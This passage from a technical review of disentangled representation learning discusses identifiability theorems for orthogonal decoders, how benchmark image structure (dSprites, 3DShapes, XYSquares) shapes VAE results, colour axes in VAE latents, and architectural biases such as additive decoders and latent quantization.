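Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that a typical orthogonal map is identifiable, but leave a precise statement and proof for future work. They regard round distributions as special cases, like Gaussian factors in linear ICA. Allen cites their work as proof that orthogonal maps are not identifiable, which is a stronger claim than they make.

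Buchholz and colleagues did prove a weaker property, which they call local identifiability. Without any restriction on the decoder, it is easy to change a code gradually and keep the same data distribution. For example, two uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the points inside a circle in that square, by an angle that falls to zero at the circle's edge, keeps the square evenly filled but makes the points' coordinates mix the factors. They showed that no gradual change of this kind can keep the columns orthogonal, provided the code stays fixed near the edges of the square.

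This would be useful in practice if labels were available for images with extreme factor values. For linear maps with orthogonal columns of randomly chosen lengths, the result holds without the requirement about the edges. Neither result rules out a completely different orthogonal solution that gradual changes would not reach.

### Dependent factors

Simon and colleagues claim identifiability for a broad class of orthogonal maps, even when the factors are dependent. Their first theorem covers independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. Their second replaces independence with the assumption that every combination of factor values within a bounded range can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

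They illustrate this assumption with a ball on a playing field. If the field is 100 metres long and 60 metres wide, the ball can be anywhere along the length, whatever its position across the width. In polar coordinates measured from the centre, the ball can be 40 metres away towards a goal but not towards a sideline. So Cartesian coordinates satisfy the assumption and polar coordinates don't. The theorem depends only on which combinations can occur, not how often, so the assumption holds even if the ball spends most of its time near one corner.

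The proof rescales both sets of latent variables so that each fills a cube, then uses the cube's edges to fix the axes:

1. At each code, the axes of the two models differ by a rotation *R*, which may include reflections and may vary from code to code.
2. The function between the codes maps faces of the cube to faces and edges to edges. This forces *R* to do no more than reorder or flip the axes along every edge.
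3. At a corner, *R* therefore doesn't change when any one latent variable changes alone.
4. An extra condition extends this to changes in several latent variables at once, so *R* is constant throughout the cube.

This argument needs two assumptions besides orthogonality and the assumption about combinations. One is that, after each factor is converted to its percentile, the decoder remains smooth and invertible up to and including the ends of the range.

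That requirement makes the theorem compatible with Buchholz and colleagues' polar counterexample. As they point out, the polar map isn't invertible on the closed square, because every angle gives the same dot when the distance is zero. But the requirement also excludes the Cartesian description of the Gaussian dots, because *x* goes to infinity as its percentile approaches 100. So the theorem for independent factors doesn't cover even a linear mixture of unbounded factors, which linear ICA can often handle. This exclusion matters less for pictures, since pixel values have limits. The theorem also doesn't cover a factor that runs through a full circle, since both ends of its range give the same picture.

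The other assumption, the extra condition in step 4, is that if *R* doesn't change when each latent variable changes alone, to any order of derivative, then it doesn't change when several change together. Simon and colleagues argue that a change in *R* that occurs only when variables change together would be "a mechanism belonging to no factor".

Without this condition, the conclusion would be false. A counterexample starts with two independent, uniform factors that fill a square. Stir the square for a short time with the velocity (sin π*w*<sub>1</sub> cos π*w*<sub>2</sub>, −cos π*w*<sub>1</sub> sin π*w*<sub>2</sub>). Points near the middle circulate, points on the edges slide along them and the corners stay still. Stirring preserves area, so the new coordinates are also uniform and independent. If *h*(*w*) is the point where *w* ends up, both sets of coordinates have orthogonal columns when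 the true decoder's column lengths at *h*(*w*) satisfy

$$\frac{\|c_1\|^2}{\|c_2\|^2} = -\frac{\partial_1 h_2\,\partial_2 h_2}{\partial_1 h_1\,\partial_2 h_1}.$$

This ratio stays positive and close to 1 over the whole square, with its values at the edges defined by limits because the formula gives 0/0 there. Nash's embedding theorem guarantees that some decoder with enough pixels has such columns. The two codes then fit the same data, and both decoders are orthogonal and well behaved at the extremes, yet each latent variable in one code mixes both factors from the other. The stirring turns the axes inside the square but not along any edge, which is the purely joint change that Simon and colleagues exclude. It is consistent with local identifiability because it moves points near the edges.

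The counterexample needs a specially chosen decoder, so Buchholz and colleagues' conjecture about typical maps could still be true. But it shows that the extra condition is essential. That condition is also hard to check, because it concerns how the true decoder relates to every rival in the allowed class. A network trained only to have orthogonal columns might not belong to that class.

Allen's conditions and those of Simon and colleagues can also lead to different answers. Suppose a robot arm swings through half a circle and extends from 1 to 2 metres, and the data record the position of its tip. Every combination of angle and extension is possible, and their columns are orthogonal, so angle and extension meet the conditions that Simon and colleagues place on a single model. But they fail Allen's second condition, because the tip moves further per degree when the arm is extended. A person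 would probably call angle and extension the factors.

### Experiments with 720 flows

To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained normalizing flows with and without a penalty on the IMA contrast, which is zero when the decoder's columns are orthogonal. They generated data from three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent, using either conformal or more general orthogonal maps. They trained 30 flows for each combination, 720 in total.

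All the models fitted the data about equally well. The ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with the penalty did much better, often recovering them almost perfectly. The penalized flows did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones, so good recovery doesn't seem to require independence, at least when every combination of factor values can occur.

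In other tests, Simon and colleagues varied the shape of the factors' domain and trained flows that were given that shape. The flows recovered the factors up to rotations and reflections that leave the shape unchanged. For conformal maps with at least three factors, their theorem predicts this result for most bounded shapes. It doesn't apply to a ball, because a ball has conformal maps onto itself that bend its interior.

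These experiments are good evidence that an orthogonality penalty can select the right solution when the data come from an orthogonal process. They provide no evidence that real data come from such a process, because every data-generating function in the main comparison had orthogonal columns. That comparison also used short vectors rather than images, and Simon and colleagues say that enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions remains an open problem.

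### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

Simon and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But the impossibility theorem applies when the decoder can be any smooth, invertible function, and every positive result here restricts the decoder further. Each result adds assumptions about both the model and the process that produced the data.

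| Result | Assumed effect of the factors on the data | Assumed distribution of the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Horan and colleagues | Orthogonal columns of length 1 | Independent, at most one Gaussian |
| Buchholz and colleagues, three or more factors | Orthogonal columns of equal length at each code | Independent, at most one Gaussian, mildly smooth |
| Allen | Orthogonal columns, each with a length that depends only on its own factor | Independent, with different curvatures of the log-density |
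| Simon and colleagues, independent factors | Orthogonal columns, good behaviour at the extremes, no purely joint change of axes | Independent, at most one Gaussian |
| Simon and colleagues, dependent factors | The same | Bounded, with every combination possible |

The entangled code from the impossibility theorem fits pictures of a disc exactly as well as position and size do, so an orthogonality assumption rules it out only because of how its decoder behaves. If the entangled code were the one that actually generated the pictures, the same assumption would rule out the true factors.

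The data can't always reveal such a mistake. In the example of the two tests, the true process breaks the assumption, but an orthogonal decoder fits the scores perfectly. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect that the latent variables mixed coaching with reading ability.

### Components of the data and factors people have in mind

Allen would count the code for the test scores as a success. By Allen's theorem, linear VAEs identify the data's independent components, which for these scores are the two principal directions. Allen adds that how coaching and reading ability were originally mixed is irrelevant to the distribution, so failing to recover the mixing is not a failure of identification.

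This position is reasonable if the aim is to describe the distribution, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know what coaching does. If the school withdraws one unit of coaching from every pupil, *z*<sub>1</sub> falls by 0.85 and *z*<sub>2</sub> rises by 0.53, so neither latent variable represents coaching alone.

The components also depend on the units of the data. Suppose the school reports the second score in tenths of a point, so that a score of 7 becomes 70. The columns become (2, 0) and (1, 10), which meet at 84 degrees. The same linear VAE would now learn latent variables of about 0.02*w*<sub>1</sub> + 1.00*w*<sub>2</sub> and 1.00*w*<sub>1</sub> − 0.02*w*<sub>2</sub>, which almost match reading ability and coaching. The change of units alters which directions are orthogonal, even though the scores contain the same information.

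Simon and colleagues include orthogonality in their definition of a factor, which avoids the question of whether true factors are orthogonal. This definition is precise, but people readily name pairs of properties that violate it. In a patch of uniform colour, making the patch brighter can raise its red, green and blue values equally, in the direction (1, 1, 1), while adding red moves it in the direction (1, 0, 0). These directions meet at about 55 degrees, so "brightness" and "amount of red" can't both be factors in the same code under this definition.

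## Why do the benchmark images suit this bias?

Most factors in dSprites and 3DShapes have nearly orthogonal Jacobian columns because of how the programs draw the images. In 3DShapes, one factor recolours the wall, another the floor and a third the object. These factors change different pixels, so their columns are exactly orthogonal. In dSprites, the columns for position and size are nearly orthogonal, as they are for the disc.

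A standard VAE's reconstruction term compares images one pixel at a time, and no part of the objective refers to walls or shapes. Training therefore encourages the VAE to separate a named factor only if that factor coincides with one of the main directions in which the pixels of similar images vary.

### Measuring pixel differences

*Data Overlap* (Michlo, James and Klein, 2022) measured how closely the benchmark factors match pixel differences. It defines the perceived distance between two images as the reconstruction error if a VAE encoded the first image and its decoder produced the second. With the usual squared error, this is the average squared difference between the two images' pixels. The paper compares this with the total number of steps by which the images' factor values differ. For example, two hearts that differ by three steps in size and two in horizontal position are five steps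 apart.

In the standard datasets, the pixel distance between images mostly agrees with their distance along each factor. Two hearts of nearly the same size, for example, share more pixels than a small heart and a large one. The match is poorer on Cars3D, which may partly explain why VAEs generally score lower there. When Michlo and colleagues trained β-VAEs on Cars3D, the distances between codes and between reconstructions both followed the pixel distances.

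The table shows the average perceived distance between images that differ in only one factor.

| Dataset | Average perceived distance for each factor |
|---|---|
| dSprites | vertical position 0.058, horizontal position 0.056, scale 0.025, shape 0.021, orientation 0.017 |
| 3DShapes | wall hue 0.112, floor hue 0.109, object hue 0.042, shape 0.021, scale 0.018, orientation 0.012 |
| Cars3D | viewing angle 0.036, type of car 0.035, elevation 0.017 |
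| SmallNORB | lighting 0.053, category of toy 0.011, rotation 0.009, individual toy 0.007, elevation 0.003 |

As Burgess and colleagues let their network store more information about dSprites images, it encoded the factors in this same order. A simple pixel comparison therefore predicts which factors a VAE will encode first.

The table also confirms that the two positions in dSprites are nearly tied, about 4% apart, and shows that wall and floor hue in 3DShapes are about 3% apart. If the local variances are as close as these averages, the noise argument doesn't explain why a VAE would separate the two hues either.

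Perceived distance can explain why similar images get similar codes. But rotating the codes doesn't change how close they are to each other, so the choice of axes must come from the diagonal noise or something else.

### Local and global variance

In the earlier cloud of small clusters, a nonlinear VAE followed the axes of the clusters instead of those of the whole cloud. With pictures, the local variance is the way pixels vary among similar images, and the global variance is the way they vary across the whole dataset. A faint pattern can change the first, and with it a VAE's axes, while barely affecting the second. Suppose two independent factors with variance 1, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, have orthogonal columns with squared lengths 1.1 and 1. Both PCA and a VAE would favour the factors themselves as axes. Now add a pixel with the value 0.1 sin(10(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>)).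 This raises the total variance from 2.1 to only 2.105, so PCA gives almost the same answer as before. But the pixel's value changes quickly with either factor, and the average of *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J* over the dataset changes a lot:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The main axes of the new matrix are 42 degrees away from the old ones. They nearly match *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>, which mix the factors almost equally. A VAE would respond to this change only if its noise were small compared with the width of the ripples and if reproducing the extra pixel reduced the reconstruction error by more than the added penalty.

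### Small changes that break the benchmarks

Zietlow and colleagues used this weakness to test whether VAEs owe their benchmark scores to the local structure of the images. They altered dSprites and 3DShapes so that an entangled code would be easier to decode, but kept every factor and its values. They didn't design the changes by hand:

1. They trained β-VAEs on the original images with different seeds and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. The first run provided a disentangled code and the second an entangled one.
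2. They froze both encoders and continued to feed them the original images, so neither code changed.
3. A third network took the true factors of each image and produced a faint pattern to add to it.
4. They trained the two decoders to reconstruct the altered images from the frozen codes. At the same time, they trained the pattern network to reduce the entangled decoder's error and increase the disentangled decoder's error.
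5. They added the finished patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on it from scratch.

The pattern network first had to compress all the factors into a single number, much like the sum *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> in the example above. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the patterns could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3DShapes. For 3DShapes, using four entangled and four disentangled models worked better than using one of each.

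Both codes were good enough to reconstruct the original images. Zietlow and colleagues say that the pattern network mainly exploited differences in how the two codes distributed their noise.

They tested six methods. Three were β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. The fourth, SlowVAE, uses sequences of images and assumes that few factors change much from one image to the next. The fifth, a plain autoencoder, was a baseline for codes with random axes. The last, permutation contrastive learning (PCL), isn't a VAE; it trains a classifier to distinguish real image sequences from shuffled ones. As a control, they added random noise with the same maximum size as the patterns to the original images. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

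| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, random noise | 3DShapes, original | 3DShapes, altered | 3DShapes, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 ± 0.06 | – | – | 0.06 ± 0.03 | – | – |
| β-VAE | 0.23 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
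| β-TCVAE | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| PCL | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

On 3DShapes, altering the images lowered the β-VAE's average score from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the plain autoencoder's score on the original images. Random noise of the same size didn't lower the score. PCL did as well on the altered images as on the originals, so the alterations hadn't hidden the factors. SlowVAE also used sequences, as PCL did, but its score fell from 0.53 to 0.13, so access to sequences doesn't explain PCL's stability.

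The evidence from dSprites is weaker. Random noise lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, and it harmed FactorVAE more than the learned patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images vary so little that the noise hides minor factors such as orientation.

The size of the effect also depends on the metric. On 3DShapes, the learned patterns lowered the β-VAE's DCI Disentanglement score from 0.73 to 0.43, while random noise alone lowered it only to 0.56, so the code kept more of its structure than a MIG of 0.09 suggests.

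Retuning didn't solve the problem. When Zietlow and colleagues varied each method's main setting on 3DShapes, much stronger regularisation recovered some of the lost MIG, but only once too many latent variables had become inactive. A model with fewer active latent variables than factors can't represent each factor with its own variable, and the researchers excluded those runs.

The failed runs on the original 3DShapes images help explain why small changes could have such a large effect. Zietlow and colleagues examined four disentangled and four entangled β-VAEs. The disentangled models stored wall hue and orientation in separate latent variables. The entangled models all mixed these factors in a similar way. Two latent variables acted as the coordinates of a point, whose angle around the centre gave the wall hue and whose distance from the centre gave the orientation.

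This is a natural way to store hue, because hues form a circle. It also suggests that a VAE trained on the original images can reach at least two competing solutions, depending on the seed. The added patterns would then only need to make the entangled solution more likely, which is much easier than creating a new one.

One objection is that the altered images contain a pattern that depends on a mixture of the factors, so an entangled code may describe the images better. As with the code for the two school tests, this is a failure only if the aim is to find particular factors rather than to describe the data.

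### A piece that jumps between squares

Michlo and colleagues broke the match between pixels and factors more directly. Their idea comes from a chess piece that always stands in the middle of a square. Moving the piece changes the pixels at its old and new positions, so if the squares all look alike, the same number of pixels changes whether it moves one square or five.

The XYSquares dataset contains images of a red, a green and a blue square on a black 64-by-64-pixel canvas. Each square is eight pixels wide and moves in steps of eight pixels, so its possible positions never overlap. Each has eight horizontal and eight vertical positions, so the three squares give six factors and 8<sup>6</sup> = 262,144 images.

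Moving one square to any other position changes exactly 128 of the image's 12,288 colour values. The images for the square's 64 positions are therefore all equally far apart, and shuffling the positions at random would not change any distance between images. A pixel-by-pixel error thus does not reveal which positions are neighbours, or that position has a horizontal and a vertical part.

Michlo and colleagues trained β-VAEs on XYSquares and on four standard datasets, using eight values of β and either 9 or 25 latent variables. They also tested Ada-GVAE, a weakly supervised method that trains on pairs of images sharing some factors. For both methods, even the best MIG and DCI scores on XYSquares were far below those on the other datasets. On XYSquares, changing one latent variable had no obvious effect that matched a factor.

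They then moved the possible positions closer together but kept eight in each direction, so the factors and the number of images stayed the same. The table shows how the spacing changes the pixels. The last column gives the angle between the pixel change from moving a square one step right and the pixel change from moving it one step up.

| Spacing in pixels | Colour values changed by 1, 2, 3 and 7 steps | Angle between right and up |
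|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128, 128, 128, 128 | 60° |
| 4 | 64, 128, 128, 128 | 76° |
| 2 | 32, 64, 96, 128 | 83° |
| 1 | 16, 32, 48, 112 | 86° |

Over five runs per setting, disentanglement improved as the spacing decreased. Michlo and colleagues attribute this to the distances, which put the positions in the right order once neighbouring positions overlap. The angles in the table suggest a second reason. At a spacing of eight, both moves empty the same 64 pixels, so the changes they cause are far from orthogonal. At a spacing of one, the two changes are almost orthogonal, which diagonal noise favours.

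XYSquares also undermines one of the arguments for the distance explanation. In every dataset, two random images are further apart on average than two that differ in one factor. Michlo and colleagues take this as further evidence that the factors are the axes that minimise a VAE's errors. But random images usually differ in several factors, so we would expect them to be further apart anyway. The gap also appears on XYSquares, where the averages are 0.031 and 0.010, even though VAEs fail to recover the factors there.

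### Changing the reconstruction loss

If pixel distances cause the failure, a different way of measuring distance should fix it without changing the images. Michlo and colleagues added a second reconstruction term that compares blurred versions of the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, \hat{x}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x, \hat{x}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(\mathrm{blur}(x), \mathrm{blur}(\hat{x})\big)$$

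Here *x̂* is the reconstruction. The blur replaces each colour value with an average over a window of 63 by 63 pixels, so a small square becomes a wide, faint patch. The closer two positions are, the more their patches overlap. The original term remains because the decoder still has to draw sharp squares. Averaging makes the blurred differences very small, so α is set to 63<sup>2</sup>, or 3,969.

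With this loss, both β-VAE and Ada-GVAE disentangled XYSquares much better over five runs per setting. The images, the factors and the penalty term were unchanged, so the reconstruction loss must itself be an inductive bias. The change of units in the school-test example had a similar effect.

However, the repair requires knowing something about the factors. A blur helps because nearby positions on the canvas have similar values of the position factors. It wouldn't help with a factor such as the identity of a letter, because similar shapes needn't have related meanings. Choosing a loss that suits the factors is a mild form of supervision, even if training uses no labels. Michlo (2022) showed in *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data* that such a loss can also be learned instead of designed by hand.

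Researchers were already replacing pixel errors for other reasons. To model the data better, *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* combined a VAE with a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It measured reconstruction error using the discriminator's internal features, so small shifts of the image affected the error less. Such a loss should also change which factors a VAE encodes. For example, if shifting a face slightly adds little to the reconstruction error, the VAE should encode the face's position less precisely.

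### Colour in natural photographs

Designed images can't show whether natural images have the structure that suits this bias. Colour is a useful test because researchers have a prediction that doesn't depend on VAEs. In natural scenes, the responses of the eye's three types of colour-sensitive cells are strongly correlated. Removing the correlations gives a brightness axis and two opponent-colour axes, red to green and blue to yellow.

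A made-up example shows how PCA can find these axes. Suppose the responses of the red-, green- and blue-sensitive cells have equal variance, red and green have a correlation of 0.98, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with blue. The first principal direction is then roughly the sum of all three responses, or brightness, and accounts for 91% of the variance. The second contrasts yellow (red and green together) with blue and accounts for about 9%. The third contrasts red with green and accounts for under 1%. Because the three variances are all different, PCA determines the axes uniquely.

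In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for these axes in VAEs trained on natural images. They studied the VAEs inside five text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.2, and trained smaller autoencoders of their own on low-resolution photographs. These autoencoders encode an image as a grid, with the same set of latent variables, called channels, at each position. To test a channel, they added the same amount to it at every position and decoded the result.

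In a VAE with three channels, one controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colours. In models with more channels, a single channel usually produced a mixture of colour changes, and different channels could shift the image towards the same colour. Small changes to a channel affected only colour, but larger ones also altered edges and textures. The larger models therefore contained the colour axes, but not as separate latent variables.

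A second test supports this interpretation. Santamaria and colleagues used a million small image patches to approximate each text-to-image model's encoder with a matrix, then computed the matrix's singular value decomposition. In all five models, the patterns that produced the strongest responses included light–dark patterns and two pairs of opponent colours. The method finds such patterns however the channels are rotated, so the result is evidence that the channels together represent these colours, but not that any one channel represents a single colour axis.

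The matrices are also only rough descriptions of the networks. On larger images, matrices used in place of both the encoder and decoder accounted for 67% to 74% of a model's response. On the small patches, a linear encoder combined with the real decoder accounted for 40% of the response on average, and for none of it in Stable Diffusion 3. But Santamaria and colleagues found similar colour patterns when they repeated the analysis with larger images, so the poor fit on small patches probably doesn't explain those patterns.

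The colour structure can be used to control the colours of generated images. Santamaria and colleagues measured how each VAE channel changed the colour of reference objects and combined the channels into one brightness direction and two opponent-colour directions. They then trained a small network to choose how far to move along each direction. On a test with finely distinguished colours, this raised the share of images in which the FLUX model produced the requested colour from 6% to 81%. However, the method needed colour measurements to find the directions, so the VAE had not fully isolated them on its own.

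### Is benchmark success an accident?

Michlo describes disentanglement in VAEs as "largely accidental". This seems right for the benchmark scores. Changing the 3DShapes images while leaving the factors intact removed most of the β-VAE's MIG score, and even a method with weak supervision failed on XYSquares. A high score is therefore evidence about a dataset's pixels as well as the method.

But neither experiment shows how common such images are in real data. Zietlow and colleagues optimised their patterns to mislead VAEs, and random noise of the same size didn't have the same effect on 3DShapes. They leave open whether real data reliably have the local structure that VAEs need. XYSquares is unusual in a different way, because real objects and cameras move continuously, and a small enough movement usually changes an image only slightly.

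Fine textures are an exception. If a shirt with vertical stripes moves sideways by the width of one stripe, almost every pixel inside it switches between light and dark. If it moves by two stripe widths, the stripes line up again and only the pixels near its edges differ. The larger movement therefore produces the smaller pixel distance, even though the movement is smooth and easy for a person to describe.

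The colour study is the best evidence here that natural images have some of the required structure. It fits Allen's view that disentanglement depends more on the structure of the data than on any particular model. But brightness and opponent colours are simple properties of small patches. The study doesn't test whether properties of whole objects, such as a person's age or a car's make, also match directions of pixel variance.

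SmallNORB may not suit this bias, because changing the lighting changes the pixels almost five times as much as changing the category of toy, and over fifteen times as much as changing the camera's elevation. A VAE that can encode only limited information would probably encode the lighting first, even if its user cared only about the toys. In photographs, a shadow or a new background can likewise change far more pixels than a smile. These problems arise even when the factors are independent, which they often aren't in real images.

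The colour study is also weak evidence that VAE noise finds the structure. The VAEs in text-to-image models typically use a β of around 10<sup>−6</sup>, which leaves almost no pressure towards particular axes, and their training adds losses that don't compare images pixel by pixel. When Santamaria and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder with three channels, it also had one channel for brightness and two for opponent colours. Its objective favours no particular axes, so something else, such as the design of the network or the training procedure, must have determined them.

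## How much comes from architecture and optimisation?

It is puzzling that the plain autoencoder found the colour axes, because ordinary networks and training treat all rotations of the code alike. A decoder's first layer can undo any rotation, and plain gradient descent favours no orientation if the starting weights next to the code are independent draws from one Gaussian. Rotating those weights rotates every later step in the same way, and the rotated start is just as likely as the original, so the final axes are random.

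A network's design can break this symmetry by limiting what the decoder can express, for example by giving each latent variable its own part of the decoder. Optimisation can break it by reaching some solutions more often than others, even if the network can express all of them equally well. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, scales the update of each weight separately, so it doesn't treat all rotations the same way. This might have helped to set the colour axes.

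### Decoders that add up separate parts

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders that split the code into blocks, draw a separate image from each block and add the images together. If a picture shows two balls, the decoder can draw each ball from a different block.

Suppose the true decoder adds two parts, *g*(*w*) = *a*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + *b*(*w*<sub>2</sub>), and a learned additive decoder with latent variables z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> reproduces every picture. In an additive decoder, the effect of z<sub>1</sub> on a pixel doesn't depend on z<sub>2</sub>, so every mixed second derivative is zero. Writing the true factors as functions of the learned code and applying the chain rule gives

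$$a''\,\frac{\partial w_1}{\partial z_1}\frac{\partial w_1}{\partial z_2} + a'\,\frac{\partial^2 w_1}{\partial z_1\partial z_2} + b''\,\frac{\partial w_2}{\partial z_1}\frac{\partial w_2}{\partial z_2} + b'\,\frac{\partial^2 w_2}{\partial z_1\partial z_2} = 0.$$

Here *a*′, *a*″, *b*′ and *b*″ are lists with one entry per pixel. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, all four coefficients must be zero. The product of ∂*w*<sub>1</sub>/∂z<sub>1</sub> and ∂*w*<sub>1</sub>/∂z<sub>2</sub> is one of these coefficients, so at each point *w*<sub>1</sub> depends on only one latent variable. The same is true of *w*<sub>2</sub>.

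This argument uses no noise or prior, and the factors don't have to be independent. It does need a decoder that is nonlinear enough, because with a linear one *a*″ and *b*″ are zero and any mixture of the factors is allowed. To extend the result from single points to the whole dataset, Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the factor values form one connected region and that each part of the decoder is one-to-one.

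To test the theorem, researchers trained additive and ordinary decoders on the same reconstruction loss, with ten random starts each. The scores below measure how well the learned blocks match the two balls, with a maximum of 100.

| What varies in the pictures | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Height of each ball | 91.5 ± 3.6 | 70.6 ± 5.2 |
| Horizontal and vertical position, all independent | 92.2 ± 4.9 | 53.9 ± 7.6 |
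| Horizontal and vertical position, dependent | 99.9 ± 0.02 | 78.1 ± 2.9 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the pictures well, so this controlled comparison is good evidence that a decoder's form can separate factors on its own. The additive decoder could also generate pictures with both balls in the upper half, a combination missing from its training data.

However, someone has to choose the blocks in advance, and the theorem doesn't separate the latent variables within a block, so a ball's horizontal and vertical positions can stay mixed. Additive decoders also can't draw one ball in front of another, so Lachapelle and colleagues left such pictures out of the position datasets. Even a single disc is a problem if position and size are separate blocks, because the pixels that brighten as the disc grows depend on where it is. Allen also points out that additivity is stronger than disentanglement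 requires and excludes changes of scale, rotation and colour.

### A few values per latent variable

Restricting each latent variable to a short list of values can also break the symmetry. The possible codes then form a grid, and rotating a grid usually moves some points off it. Suppose a disc's position *p* and size *s* can each be −1, 0 or 1. The aligned code (*p*, *s*) needs three values per latent variable. The rotated code (*p* + *s*, *s* − *p*) needs five, so a limit of three rules it out.

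The limit doesn't rule out every mixed code, so something else has to favour the codes that keep position and size in separate latent variables. Of the 362,880 ways to assign the nine discs to the nine grid points, only 72 separate position from size.

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) restrict each latent variable of their autoencoder, QLAE, to ten values learned during training, so the possible codes form a grid. They conjecture that the simplest way to generate the images from such a grid is close to the true one. To discourage complicated functions, they use unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

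The table compares models by modularity, averaged over four image datasets. Modularity is 1 when each latent variable contains information about only one factor.

| Model | Modularity |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 |
| QLAE | 0.76 |
| QLAE without weight decay | 0.63 |
| QLAE with one list of values shared by all latent variables | 0.68 |

All the models used the same decoder design, so the table supports the claim that both the grid and the weight decay help. But Hsu and colleagues say they don't understand why the method works as well as it does. They also warn that it may suit the benchmarks too well, because the benchmark factors also take a limited number of values. However, QLAE could represent factors with up to 40 values by using several latent variables.

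*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combined a grid of 12 values per latent variable with penalties on total correlation and mixed second derivatives. The derivative penalty pushes the decoder towards additivity without building it into the architecture. Tripod's average modularity was 0.78. It fell to 0.73 without the total correlation penalty, to 0.70 without the derivative penalty and to 0.56 with 144 values per latent variable instead of 12.

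The coarse grid therefore seems to matter most, but these tests probably overstate how much each part contributes. Hsu and colleagues tuned the settings for the complete model and didn't retune them after removing a part. They also used labels to pick the training checkpoint with the best modularity, which someone with unlabelled images couldn't do.

The two studies tested QLAE and β-TCVAE on the same four datasets but used different networks. QLAE's lead in modularity was 0.18 in the 2023 study (0.76 against 0.58) and 0.06 in the 2024 study (0.68 against 0.62). The different networks may have caused this change, but the studies also differed in tuning and number of seeds.

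### Sparse Jacobians

Diagonal noise leaves the axes undetermined when two directions have equal variance. Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, tried to resolve this by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. The penalty changes the objective, not the network, but it restricts how latent variables can affect pixels, as an additive decoder does.

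Suppose one latent variable changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, so that the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation leaves the sum of the squared entries at 2 but raises the sum of their absolute values from 2 to 2.83. The penalty on absolute values therefore favours latent variables that each affect few pixels.

This penalty would separate the horizontal and vertical position of a square, because a sideways move changes only the left and right edges while a diagonal move changes all four. It wouldn't help with a disc, whose edge looks the same from every direction. Ordinary VAEs don't have this penalty, so it can't explain how they separate the two positions in dSprites.

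Rhodes and Lee tested the penalty on pictures of three identical black dots, where the dots' movements have equal variance by symmetry. They trained ten models with the penalty and ten with each of six older methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. They measured local disentanglement by calculating MIG and modularity only on images whose factors all lay close to a randomly chosen combination, then averaging over 20 such samples. Models trained with the penalty scored significantly higher on both measures than those trained with any of the older methods.

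Over the whole dataset, the penalised model's scores were indistinguishable from those of β-VAE. Rhodes and Lee explain that one latent variable may follow a dot in one part of the dataset while a different latent variable follows it elsewhere. Identical dots make this worse, because swapping two of them leaves the picture unchanged, so no encoder can tell which dot has which label. The penalty also helps little when several factors move the same object, such as a robot arm.

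### Changing the network but not the objective

Most comparisons of VAEs, including the one by Locatello and colleagues, change the objective and keep the network fixed. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compares what it calls VAE architectures on five datasets and finds that none is best on all of them. But variants such as DIP-VAE differ from a standard VAE in their objective, so this result is weak evidence about network design.

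*Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) changed the decoder. An ordinary image decoder expands the code into a picture through a series of growing grids. This one copies the whole code to every pixel position, attaches the position's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and then applies the same filters everywhere. To place an object, the network only has to compare the code with the coordinates. The change improved disentanglement, most of all on datasets with small objects.

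This design can't determine the axes by itself, because its first layer can still undo a rotation of the code. It more plausibly helps by making accurate, smoothly varying positions easier to learn, which gives the diagonal noise a suitable decoder to act on.

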